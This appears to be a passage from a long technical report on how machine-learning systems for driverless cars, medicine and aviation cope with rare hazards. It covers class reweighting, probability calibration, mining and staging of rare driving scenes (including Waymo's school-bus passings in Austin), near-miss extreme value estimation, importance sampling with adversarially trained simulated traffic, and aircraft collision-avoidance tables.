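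Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, tracked how a small network learned four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with ten. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40, but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, both kinds of training end with the same result, so weighting mainly helps the network learn the rare classes sooner.

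Another option is to train a network normally and then retrain only its last layer with weights. This layer has far fewer parameters, so it often can't fit every example and the weights keep their effect. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, worked out the weight that gives both classes the same error rate in a simplified model:

weight = *r* + (*r* − 1) × δ/(2π − δ)

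Here π is the rare class's share of the examples, *r* is the number of common examples per rare one, and δ is the number of features entering the last layer divided by the number of examples. If the rare class makes up 20% of the data and δ is 0.2, the best weight is 7 rather than the class ratio of 4.

The formula works only when δ is less than 2π, so the number of rare examples must be more than half the number of features. With fewer, no weight makes the error rates equal, and the model keeps doing worse on the rare class. By this rule, an image network with 512 features in its last layer would need more than 256 hazard examples. Features often overlap, so the practical requirement may be lower, but ten clips would support fewer than 20 features.

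### How balancing distorts probabilities

Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, and a team discards healthy patients at random until half of its training data are ill. It keeps 1 healthy patient in 99. By Bayes' rule, for a patient with given features:

odds of disease = overall odds of disease × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more common those features are among ill patients than among healthy ones. Random discarding leaves it alone but raises the overall odds from 1/99 to 1, so the model's stated odds are 99 times too high. If π is the true share of ill patients and *b* is their share of the training data, the correction is:

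true odds = stated odds × [π/(1 − π)] × [(1 − *b*)/*b*]

For a stated probability of 50%, the stated odds are 1 and the true odds are 1/99, which is a probability of 1%.

| Probability stated after balancing | True probability when 1% of patients are ill |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1% |
| 90% | 8.3% |
| 99% | 50% |

In logistic regression, the correction subtracts ln 99, about 4.6, from the model's constant term and leaves everything else unchanged. King and Zeng (2001) popularised it in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, a study of events such as wars. They also warned that ordinary logistic regression can sharply underestimate the chance of a rare event, and proposed a separate correction for that. Adjusting for balanced data requires knowing the true prevalence, or at least a plausible range. Zelig, a statistics package that implements their method, accepts either.

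Many medical researchers balance their data without making any such correction. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) tested the effect in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*. They trained logistic regression models on 2,695 women with ovarian or nearby tumours, 19% of which were malignant, and tested the models on another 674 women. The AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 whether they undersampled, oversampled, used SMOTE or left the data alone. But balancing made *calibration*, the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes, much worse. The balanced models' log odds were 1.3 to 1.5 too high, close to the 1.4 expected from the formula, so patients with a predicted risk of 50% had a true risk of roughly 20%.

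Without balancing, the models detected only about 30% of malignant tumours at the usual alarm threshold of 50%. Balancing helped them catch more, but so did lowering the threshold to 19.2%, the share of malignant tumours in the training data. With either approach, the models detected 69–75% of malignant tumours and correctly cleared 74–78% of benign ones.

A threshold can also reflect how bad each mistake is. If missing a tumour is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a calibrated model should raise an alarm whenever the risk of a tumour is above 1%. A hospital can change that threshold later without retraining the model, and doctors can still read the model's output as the probability of a tumour.

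*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, using eight types of model, including neural networks and tree-based methods. Balancing lowered the AUC by a median of 0.002 to 0.01. It worsened the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, by 0.029 to 0.080. On one dataset, where 4% of people had undiagnosed diabetes, undersampling worsened a model's Brier score from 0.027 to 0.184. Predicting a 4% risk for everyone would have scored 0.038.

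Balancing clearly helped in only one case, predicting low blood sugar in intensive care, where undersampling raised the AUC from 0.88 to 0.91. That dataset had 3.7 million readings, so plenty of events remained after undersampling. Even there, the Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118. Andersen and colleagues tested only equal class sizes, and milder rebalancing might do less harm.

Researchers disagree about how well a later correction can repair the harm resampling does to calibration. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues fixed the average overestimate in nearly all their simulations by refitting the constant term on the original data. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested two types of tree-based model on five datasets and found that one recalibration step removed the harm. But Andersen and colleagues cite simulations in which standard corrections couldn't fully remove the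 miscalibration.

The balancing method also matters. In Liu's tests, SMOTE added only 0.009 to the average calibration error, while undersampling raised it from 0.008 to 0.395 on a dataset with 70 common cases for every rare one. However, the prevalence formula can correct the miscalibration from undersampling but not from SMOTE, because SMOTE's blended examples change which features are associated with the disease as well as how common the disease is.

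### When a lower threshold isn't enough

The ovarian cancer models used only three measurements that doctors already knew to be relevant: age, the size of the tumour and the number of small growths inside it. A camera system has to learn for itself what a person lying in the road looks like. If it gives that person the same score as a shadow, lowering the threshold enough to detect the person will make the car brake for shadows too. Weighting might help the model learn the difference, so the clinical results don't rule out weighting for driving.

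Extreme rarity makes reweighting difficult. In *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried to predict crashes in two simulated control tasks, a lunar lander and a walking robot, where safe moments outnumbered dangerous ones by more than 10,000 to one. They used one model to remove obviously safe moments, trained a second model on the harder ones, and then refined it using only runs that ended in a crash. This worked better than sampling safe and dangerous moments equally.

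For the lander, the final system recognised 99.18% of dangerous moments and 99.06% of safe ones. Because there were about 12,600 safe moments for every dangerous one, those rates imply roughly 119 false alarms for each danger caught. The corresponding figure for the walking robot is about 1,400. A car that braked unnecessarily this often would itself be dangerous.

### Ten clips remain ten clips

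Reweighting can't help with a hazard that is missing from the data, because there are no examples to weight. It also can't fix misleading outcomes. For example, giving asthma patients more weight in the pneumonia records would only have strengthened the false rule that asthma protects them.

When a few examples of a hazard do exist, weighting them more heavily amplifies their coincidences and labeling errors along with the useful information. Suppose a dataset has ten clips of people lying in the road, each given a weight of 10,000. If seven happen to show wet tarmac, those seven count as much as 70,000 ordinary clips, and the model may learn to look for wet tarmac. One wrong label among the ten counts as much as 10,000 wrong labels on ordinary clips. If all ten clips were filmed in daytime, reweighting them can't teach the model what a person lying in the road looks like at night.

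According to Wang's result for logistic regression, going from ten independent hazard examples to 1,000 would cut the typical error in the estimates to about a tenth, while adding 100 million ordinary examples would hardly change it. Zheng and colleagues likewise got their improvement on a rare lane change from new recordings of that manoeuvre, not from repeating the ones they had.

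## Can rare hazards be sought out or staged on purpose?

If ten clips of a person lying in the road aren't enough, a team can go looking for more. It can search its existing recordings, program customers' cars to send particular clips, stage the hazard, or study near misses instead of crashes. All four are much faster than waiting for hazards to appear in ordinary data, but they mostly find hazards that somebody thought to look for.

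### Searching old recordings

For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched Waymo's driving logs for unusual scenes and published 4,021 of them, each 20 seconds long. This is about 22 hours of driving, although the paper gives 12. They sorted the logs into 11 categories, such as construction zones, cyclists, debris and cut-ins (where another vehicle pulls sharply across the car's path). For most categories, they applied written rules to labels that Waymo's software had already attached to the footage. The full list in the supplement includes cyclists losing control nearby, people in uniform directing traffic, and flooded roads. For one category, they used Gemini, a Google language model that also takes images, to search for particular rare objects.

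The automatic search kept 6,888 of 6,391,012 miles of recent logs, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers then rejected 70% of those miles, leaving about 2,070, or one in every 3,100.

With the search, the reviewers could skip almost all of the 6.4 million miles. But the figure of one mile in 3,100 covers all the categories combined, and many of the scenes aren't especially rare. The logs had only about a 47% chance of containing even one example of a hazard that happens once in 10 million miles.

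The reviewers checked only the footage the search had kept, so the 70% rejection rate doesn't measure how much the search missed. If it missed as many unusual miles as it found, someone who watched 10,000 miles of the discarded footage would find about three. Estimating the number of misses to within 20% would require finding about 96, as in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, which would mean watching about 300,000 miles.

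The misses are also unlikely to be random. The rules depend on labels from Waymo's own detection and tracking software, so a pedestrian the software never detected can't trigger the pedestrian rule.

In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) relied more heavily on a language model. They cut driving logs from Motional, a driverless-car company, into 30-second clips and had Gemini rate the difficulty of each from 1 to 10, using front-camera footage. Clips that scored 5 or more went to human experts, who confirmed 81.72% of them. This rate isn't comparable to Waymo's 30%, because Motional's engineers had already filtered the logs and the two teams used different standards for what counts as unusual. The final dataset has 20,000 clips of 20 seconds each.

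nuReasoning includes a clip only if an unusual object changed what the car did, for example by making it brake or change lanes. This excludes clips of odd things that don't matter, like a man in a chicken costume on the pavement. It could also exclude the most dangerous failures, such as a car driving straight past a fallen cyclist without slowing down, because the cyclist didn't change the car's behaviour.

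In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) recorded new footage instead of searching an archive. They drove around south-west Germany for two years on routes chosen to include many construction zones and intersections, then picked out 1,000 scenes for their KITScenes LongTail dataset. Some of these scenes are rare in earlier datasets but not on the road. Night driving, for example, counts as long-tail because about 88% of the scenes in nuScenes, a widely used older collection, are from daytime.

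| Dataset | Scenes | How the researchers chose them | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| WOD-E2E | 4,021 × 20 seconds | Written rules and a Gemini search, then human review | Hazards that Waymo's software didn't detect |
| nuReasoning | 20,000 × 20 seconds | Difficulty ratings from Gemini, then human review | Hazards that the car didn't react to |
| KITScenes LongTail | 1,000 × 9 seconds | Planned routes, then filtering for unusual conditions | Hazards uncommon in one part of Germany |

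### Does training on the scenes help?

Training on Waymo's dataset slightly raised a model's average score on a separate set of unusual scenes, from 7.14 to 7.22 out of 10. Using more cameras added about another 0.08. For each scene, human raters scored three possible paths from 0 to 10. A model gets a path's score if it stays close to that path, and a lower score the further it strays, down to a minimum of 4.

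The best outside entry that Xu and colleagues describe averaged 7.99 on the public test. Because of the minimum score, a model could average 8 by driving perfectly in two-thirds of the scenes and very badly in the rest. The score still seems meaningful. When the researchers ran the rated paths in a simulator with reacting traffic, the path with the best score was also the simulator's best 82% of the time, compared with 51% when paths were ranked by distance from the human driver's path.

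Huang and colleagues found a larger effect. On their own test scenes, a model trained on nuReasoning scored 65.0 out of 100, compared with 52.6 for the same design trained on NAVSIM, an older public driving benchmark. Teaching the nuReasoning model to explain the scenes as well as plan a path raised its score to 73.1. But on NAVSIM's test, this model scored 72.7, compared with 82.0 for the one trained on NAVSIM. The datasets use different cameras, so not all of the gap comes from the choice of scenes. Still, training only on difficult clips risks making a model worse at ordinary driving.

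There is little evidence on how many clips of each kind to include. Work zones make up a large share of nuReasoning, and capping them at 20% of the training data lowered the score from 73.1 to 68.1. The cap also made the training set smaller, so it is unclear whether the score fell because of the new mix or just because there was less data.

In KITScenes LongTail, Wagner and colleagues tested ten models that write out their reasoning before planning a path. In 50–97% of scenes, depending on the model, at least one action in the written reasoning didn't match the planned path. For example, the reasoning might include slowing down for a closed lane while the path continues at the same speed. For eight of the ten models, carrying out the written actions with a simple steering model gave better results than the originally planned path. More footage of closed lanes might not help much if a model's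 reasoning already includes the right response but its planned path doesn't follow it.

### Asking a fleet for particular clips

Customers' cars can't upload everything they film, so software in the car has to choose, using conditions called *triggers*.

Tesla described one method in *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data*, a patent application published in 2020 that names Andrej Karpathy, then its head of AI, as the inventor. Engineers train a small classifier on some examples of a hazard, such as stop signs partly hidden by branches, and send it to the fleet to find more. The classifier reuses calculations from the car's main neural network, so it needs little extra computing power. When its score is high enough, the car uploads the footage. People label the new clips, and the engineers retrain the main network and repeat the process.

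Triggers can also be simple rules. In a 2021 talk at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, Karpathy said that Tesla had written 221 triggers for one project, including sharp braking and disagreement between the radar and the cameras. After seven rounds of collection, the team had a million ten-second clips.

A trigger can be useful without being very accurate. Suppose 1 clip in 100,000 shows a person lying in the road, and a trigger catches nine in ten of these but also fires on 1 in every 10,000 ordinary clips. The fleet would upload about 109 of every million clips, and nine of those would show the hazard. To collect 1,000 examples, the cars would have to check about 111 million clips, but people would have to look at only about 12,000.

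The classifier needs initial examples, so it can't search for a hazard that nobody has recorded or imagined. A more open-ended trigger compares the software with the human driver. In what Tesla calls *shadow mode*, new software runs in the background while a person drives. If the driver swerves and the software would have carried on, the car can save the clip, even if no engineer anticipated what was in the road.

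Saving clips whenever the driver's actions differ from the software's output produces many useless ones, because people often swerve and brake for mundane reasons. It also misses any hazard that neither the driver nor the software detects. It can't work in a driverless taxi, so a robotaxi company has to find its cars' mistakes in other ways, such as staff monitoring, complaints or other people's cameras.

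### Staging the hazard

Engineers can create a hazard on a test track whenever they like. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, moves a child-sized dummy out from behind parked cars as the test car approaches. A team could collect training data by repeating this test at ten speeds, in five kinds of light and with four dummies, which would produce 200 recordings within days. Recording 200 real children running into the road would take far longer, and some of them would be hurt.

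But the recordings would all show the same track and the same four dummies. A model could learn to brake for the dummies' stiff walk or the platform they move on. To check for this, the team would have to test the model somewhere else, preferably on footage of real people. Dummies also don't hesitate, turn back or freeze unless somebody programs them to.

Staging is easier when the real object is available and harmless, such as a school bus with its lights flashing. In December 2025, Waymo went to Austin, Texas, to record buses doing this.

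### The school buses in Austin

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals and stay stopped until it turns them off. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly drove past stopped buses in Austin. The school district discovered this when it checked footage from its bus cameras after a similar case in Atlanta. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the district's bus drivers had not reported any of the incidents.

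In a letter published by NHTSA, the district counted 19 passings since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past just after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. Five of the 19 happened after Waymo told the district on 5 November that it had updated its software.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had stopped or were stopping for the buses, then set off again too soon. Waymo had designed them not to block buses and other priority vehicles. After Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users will do, the software sometimes classified the car as being in the bus's way and moved it. Waymo installed the fix between 5 and 17 November, so some of the five later incidents may have involved cars that did not yet have it.

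The staged session followed in early December. Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's buses, says in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that he offered his buses and parking lot for testing. For the four-hour session, Waymo brought two cars and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo confirmed in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* that it had collected data with the district on various light patterns and conditions. The aim was apparently to help the cars recognise bus signals and respond to them (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

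Hafezizadeh said there were another two or three violations afterwards. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one from 12 January. The Waymo stopped for the bus and queried a remote human assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The district reported another Waymo incident two days later, and Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reports one on 25 March.

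In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the software fix had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo says its cars have had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

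The staged session didn't end the problem, but it may still have helped. The faulty software was in wide release for only about two months before the repair was finished, while NHTSA had up to a year of incidents from after the repair. More than half of the incidents could fall in the later period even if the weekly rate dropped a lot. NHTSA is keeping the total confidential, and nobody has published how many stopped buses the cars met in each period or what Waymo did with the recordings.

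Footage of light patterns probably could not have fixed the original fault, because the cars in the recall had already stopped or slowed for the bus and their error was in deciding when to leave. Better recognition might have helped on 12 January, when the car had to send a query about the signals. But to train the decision about when to leave, Waymo would need to record whole encounters, in which the bus waits, children cross, and other drivers go past while the car stays stopped.

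### Collecting rare cases in medicine

Doctors can't stage a dangerous reaction in a patient, so they pool cases in a *registry*, which gathers records of one condition from many hospitals. Larach and colleagues (2010) analysed 286 likely cases of malignant hyperthermia, a dangerous reaction to anaesthetics, that were reported to a North American registry between 1987 and 2006. That is about 14 a year for most of a continent, and a single hospital might go decades without seeing one.

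Registries of this kind depend on doctors recognising the condition and reporting it, so they tend to miss mild and misdiagnosed cases. They also usually leave out patients who had no reaction. A team training a model has to get those patients' records from another source, such as a hospital, and the model may then learn to tell registry forms from hospital records instead of learning the signs of the reaction.

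Hospitals can also pool their ordinary records, but privacy rules often make it hard to send these to one place, so some use *federated learning*. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients and sends only the changed parameters to a central computer, which averages them and returns the result. In *Federated Learning Enables Big Data for Rare Cancer Boundary Detection* (2022), Pati and colleagues did this with brain scans of 6,314 glioblastoma patients at 71 sites. The shared model outlined the surgically targetable part of the tumour 33% better than a model trained on public data.

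Pooling data from hospitals fills gaps that differ between them, such as an infection found in only a few states. It doesn't help with gaps they all share, such as the missing outcomes of asthma patients with pneumonia who didn't receive intensive care.

*Enrichment* means choosing patients so that rare cases make up more of the data. If 5 in every 1,000 women at a screening clinic have breast cancer, the clinic would have to screen 100,000 women to get 500 with cancer. A team that starts from the cancer records can select 500 women with cancer, add 500 healthy women, and prepare 1,000 sets of scans instead of 100,000.

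Results on such a sample can mislead people who don't know how it was made. Suppose a model detects 90% of the cancers and raises a false alarm for 5% of healthy women. In the enriched sample, 95% of its alarms are correct, but at the clinic only about 8% are. The detection rate may also be lower at the clinic, because the cancers with the clearest records were often the easiest to find.

### From near misses to crashes

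The 100-Car Study, an American project that put cameras and sensors in ordinary cars, recorded 761 near-crashes and 69 crashes. Near misses can supply training examples, and traffic engineers also use them to estimate how often crashes will happen at places that have had few or none.

For that, the engineers need a measure of how close each encounter came to a crash. One is *post-encroachment time*, the gap between one vehicle leaving a patch of road and another arriving there. A gap of three seconds is comfortable, half a second is frightening, and zero is a crash. The engineers count the encounters below some threshold, such as 1.5 seconds, see how quickly the counts fall as the gap shrinks, and extend that pattern down to zero.

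*Extreme value theory* tells them what shape the pattern should have. Averages of many measurements tend towards a bell curve, whatever the measurements are. In a similar way, values beyond a strict enough threshold tend towards a family of curves called the generalised Pareto distribution. If *N* is the number of near misses per year and *d* is the distance from the threshold to a crash, here 1.5 seconds, then:

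expected crashes per year = *N* × (1 + ξ*d*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets how quickly near misses thin out as they get closer to a crash, and the shape ξ sets whether this thinning speeds up or slows down. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes *N* × e^(−*d*/σ). When ξ is negative, the curve stops at a fixed point, and if that point comes before a gap of zero, the formula predicts no crashes.

Suppose cameras at a junction record 500 near misses in a month, or 6,000 a year, and the average one is 0.2 seconds under the threshold. All three curves below fit that average.

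| Shape ξ | Scale σ | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.22 seconds | 1 in 16 years |
| 0 | 0.20 seconds | 3.3 a year |
| 0.1 | 0.18 seconds | 14 a year |

The highest estimate is about 220 times the lowest. With 500 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.045, so a month of video could barely rule out the values at either end of the table. Ten times as much video would narrow the range considerably, and collecting it would still be far quicker than waiting for crashes.

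*The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation* (Songchitruksa and Tarko, 2006) tested the method on right-angle crashes at 12 junctions with traffic lights. At seven of them, the estimate fell within the range consistent with the junction's crash history. The estimates were imprecise because the observation periods were short. In a simulation, three to six weeks of observation gave about the same precision as four years of crash records. That is much faster, but seven out of 12 is too few to rely on the method at a single junction.

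The estimate also depends on crashes being more extreme near misses, and sometimes they have a different cause. For example, nearly all of the 6,000 near misses might come from alert drivers who leave small safety margins but brake or steer when they have to. The curve fitted to their near misses predicts one crash in 16 years. Five times a year, though, a driver looking at a phone might go through the red light without braking, with two of these encounters ending in a crash. Those five encounters are less than 0.1% of the data and barely affect the curve, so the estimate is about 0.06 crashes a year when the real number is about two.

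Driverless cars could have this problem too. A car that detects pedestrians late will have many close calls, which are a useful warning, but a car that never detects a certain kind of pedestrian may have no close calls until it hits one. When a Waymo drives past a stopped school bus and no child is crossing, the gap to the nearest child may be large, so a measure based on gaps would count the encounter as safe.

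Near misses have another drawback as training data. Somebody usually did the right thing in time, so a model can learn from them how people avoid a collision, but it gets fewer examples of encounters in which a collision is unavoidable and the best choice is to hit something at a lower speed.

### Keeping track of what was chosen

After a search or a staged session, the share of hazards in the dataset depends mainly on how hard the team looked for them. A team can correct for this, as NHTSA does with its crash sample, if it records how likely each clip was to be picked.

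The public driving datasets don't provide enough information for this. Xu and colleagues report how much footage their search kept from one batch of logs, but not how likely each scene was to be selected. Huang and colleagues warn that their dataset doesn't represent everyday driving. Someone who counted the work zones in nuReasoning would learn very little about how often a car meets one.

Keeping a small random sample of the clips the search rejected is an inexpensive precaution. A carmaker that kept 1% of a million rejected clips would have about 10,000 that no rule had selected. An unlisted hazard that appeared in 1 in 1,000 clips would show up about ten times. One as rare as a person lying in the road probably wouldn't show up at all.

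The selection can also happen outside the company. Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety, argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the known passings are probably a small part of the total, because many school buses have no enforcement cameras. This is a guess, since nobody has counted the others, but the Austin school district's experience supports it. The district learned of its own cases only from the video. A district without cameras on its buses could have no record of any passings even if the cars never stopped.

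## Can simulators supply the missing hazards?

A simulator can produce a hazard as often as a team wants without hurting anyone. Engineers can put a child behind a parked van, run the scene a million times, and change the light, the speed and the road surface each time.

Physics determines some of what happens in such a scene. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 7 metres in half a second of reaction time, then needs about 12 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. On ice, where it might brake at only 1 metre per second squared, it needs about 96 metres to stop after the driver reacts. Engineers can calculate these distances even if their fleet has never driven on ice.

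But physics doesn't determine whether the child keeps running, freezes or turns back, so the simulator also needs a *behaviour model*, a set of rules or probabilities for what people do next. Traditional simulators use explicit equations and rules for all of this, while newer ones, called world models, learn to generate the sensor data.

### Replayed logs and closed-loop simulation

The simplest simulations replay a recorded drive with new software controlling the car. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares this to stepping into a video, where the other traffic moves but doesn't react to what the car does.

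When a simulator replays a recorded drive, the other drivers repeat what they did in the recording, even if the new software drives differently. Suppose a van cut in front of the test car, which braked, but the new software changes lanes instead. In the replay, a driver in the next lane carries on at the recorded speed and goes straight through the test car, a crash that a real driver would probably have avoided by slowing down. A replay can also hide a crash. If a driver in the recording slowed down to let the test car merge, that driver will still slow down for new software that merges much more aggressively.

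Replays work well when the software's output doesn't affect the scene. A team can use one to check whether new software detects a pedestrian in old footage. Testing how the car drives usually requires closed-loop simulation, where the surroundings react to it. Waymo reports tens of billions of simulated miles and uses a separate AI model to pick out bad driving, but it doesn't say how many hazards this has revealed.

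Simulating 10 billion miles is much easier than driving them, but if hazards occur at their real-world rate, nearly all the computation simulates uneventful driving.

### Making crashes common without losing the true rate

Suppose a car has a one in a million chance of crashing on each simulated trip, and a team wants to measure that chance to within about 10%. The typical error of such an estimate, as a share of the true rate, is roughly:

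1/√(number of crashes observed)

The team therefore needs about 100 crashes, which takes 100 million trips.

*Importance sampling* gets there much faster. The team simulates trips from a more dangerous distribution, *q*, instead of the natural one, *p*, and gives each crash a weight of *p*/*q*. Over *n* trips:

estimated crash rate = (1/*n*) × Σ *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), summed over the trips *x* that end in a crash

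If crashes happen once in 100 trips under *q* and the weights are nearly constant, each crash has a weight of about 1/10,000. The team can then run 10,000 trips, see about 100 crashes, and estimate the rate as 100 × 0.0001/10,000, or one in a million. This takes a ten-thousandth of the trips that ordinary sampling would need for the same precision.

The same identity justifies reweighting training data, but a simulator can produce new examples, so the estimate doesn't depend on a few existing ones.

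The weights are easy to calculate when the behaviour model uses explicit probabilities. If drivers in a certain position cut in 1 time in 1,000, and the test makes them do it 1 time in 10, each cut-in multiplies the trip's weight by 0.01. Ten cut-ins on one trip would multiply it by 10⁻²⁰, so a good test changes the probabilities of only a few decisions.

A badly chosen *q* can produce an estimate that looks precise but is wrong. Suppose half of all crashes involve cars cutting in and the other half involve cars reversing out of driveways. The team makes cut-in crashes happen in 1 trip in 100 but leaves reversing crashes at about 1 in a million. In 10,000 trips, there is a 99% chance of seeing no reversing crashes. The estimate will then be about half the true rate, and the 100 or so cut-in crashes will make it look reliable. In the other 1% of cases, one reversing crash will push the estimate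 to about 50 times the true rate. The estimate is correct on average over many such studies, but a team usually runs only one.

### Training other cars to attack

Choosing a good *q* is difficult in traffic because every vehicle can do something different every tenth of a second. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to choose it. They started with a simulation of natural traffic fitted to recorded driving. The network selects the moments when a nearby vehicle might do something dangerous, such as cutting in, and sets the probability that it does. The rest of the time, all the vehicles drive naturally.

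The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and adjusts its parameters according to the reward it receives. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because nearly every moment of a simulated drive is uneventful and adds only noise, the problem Liu and Feng's theorem describes. The researchers therefore estimated how critical each moment was, meaning how likely the tested car was to crash within about a second. They deleted the uncritical moments and joined the critical ones in sequence. The reward at the end of a drive then passed back only through moments that could have contributed to a crash.

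They first tried this on a simpler task, in which the network controlled the eight nearest vehicles and earned 20 points for every crash. Deleting the uncritical moments removed 80.5% of the drives entirely and 99.3% of all time steps. Trained on the remaining data, the network learned to cause crashes, while a network trained on all the data made no progress. In one crash, three vehicles boxed in the tested car. In another, a vehicle cut in and made the tested car brake, and 2.8 seconds later a second vehicle changed lanes and caused the crash. The 28 time steps in between were uncritical, so deleting them put the two manoeuvres next to each other in the training data.

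Rewarding crashes is a good way to find weaknesses, but it doesn't produce a good estimate of the crash rate. For that, Feng and colleagues gave a reward of zero for a drive without a crash, and for a drive with one:

reward = −(weight under the learned *q*) × (weight under the *q* used to collect training data)

On average, this equals the negative of the variance of the crash-rate estimate, apart from a constant. The network therefore does best by frequently producing the crashes that contribute most to the true rate, which keeps their weights small.

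The researchers kept the second *q* fixed throughout training. When they instead let the network collect data with its own changing *q*, crashes became more frequent during training, but the finished test underestimated the true rate.

The table shows how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence.

| Test | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
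| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the two-lane highway, the trained traffic raised the crash rate from about 1 in 6.3 million tests to 1 in 310, roughly a 20,000-fold increase. The speed-up was only about a tenth of that because the weights varied. With constant weights, about 9,400 tests would have been enough.

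For the track tests, the researchers used a Lincoln running open-source driving software. The car drove on a real road among virtual vehicles, so it could hit them without damage. At least one test in six must have ended in a virtual crash, because a lower crash rate could not have given this precision in so few tests. The figures for natural traffic on the tracks must have been calculated rather than measured, since 25 million tests are too many to run with a real car.

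Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they match the results of their simulation of natural traffic. If that simulation is wrong, a test can be 100,000 times faster and still give the wrong crash rate for real roads. Their test also varied only the other vehicles and the road layout, so it did not cover hazards such as fog or a person lying in the road.

### Does the car drive better afterwards?

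In an earlier paper, *Learning to Collide*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2020) also used reinforcement learning to generate dangerous traffic. They trained a model to place a cyclist so that a simulated car would hit them. The researchers warned that searching for the worst case can produce scenes that would almost never happen, such as a vehicle adjusting its path and speed to ram the tested car. The tested car used a simple controller that followed a set route, so its crashes are weak evidence about cars that watch for cyclists.

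Researchers have since tried to keep the attacks believable. *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (2024) adds a reward for driving like a person and usually weights it more heavily than the reward for causing danger. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applies dense reinforcement learning to tests that adapt to the car.

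These methods make testing more efficient, but they don't fix the weaknesses they find. Feng and colleagues left training for future study. Feng suggests in the University of Michigan's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* that the simulated attackers could also speed up training. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) is one of the later projects to use adversarial methods for training.

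There is some evidence that training on synthetic hazards helps. ChauffeurNet drove better after training with altered paths and collision penalties, but the tests were in simulation and the hazards were fairly simple.

Training also raises a problem that testing doesn't. If a team uses the weights *p*/*q* in training, a one-in-a-million crash again counts for only a millionth of the average, although the estimate of that average is less noisy. If the team leaves the weights out, the car trains in traffic where other drivers endanger it far more often than real drivers would, and it may learn to brake for harmless traffic. The team has to choose a target distribution between these extremes, as it does when it reweights recorded data.

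### Aircraft that learned from simulated encounters

Aviation has a better example of training on simulated hazards. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) estimates that mid-air collisions involving passenger jets happen about once every 650 million flight hours. At today's traffic levels, that is roughly one collision every nine years, far too few to train on.

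The current warning system, TCAS, uses rules written by experts to tell pilots when to climb or descend. Its planned successor, ACAS X, looks up the best instruction in a large table. Engineers calculated the table from a simplified model of two aircraft, which includes their relative altitude, their climb rates, the previous instruction and the time until they meet. The model assumes that the other aircraft accelerates up or down at random and that pilots take a varying amount of time to respond. The calculation assigns a very large penalty to a collision and a small one to an unnecessary instruction.

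The calculation starts at the moment the aircraft meet and works backwards. For each situation *s* and instruction *a*:

cost(*s*, *a*) = immediate cost of *a* + Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × lowest cost available from *s*′

Here *s*′ is a situation that could follow. Some of the results might not have occurred to a human designer. If the other aircraft is at almost the same altitude but still some way off, it can be better to wait until it is clear which way it will go.

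Engineers tested the system with a more detailed encounter model. Researchers had fitted models of this kind to nine months of radar tracks covering much of the United States. One part of the model generates the aircraft's starting positions and speeds, and another generates their changes from moment to moment. The main measure was how often two aircraft had a near mid-air collision, which means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

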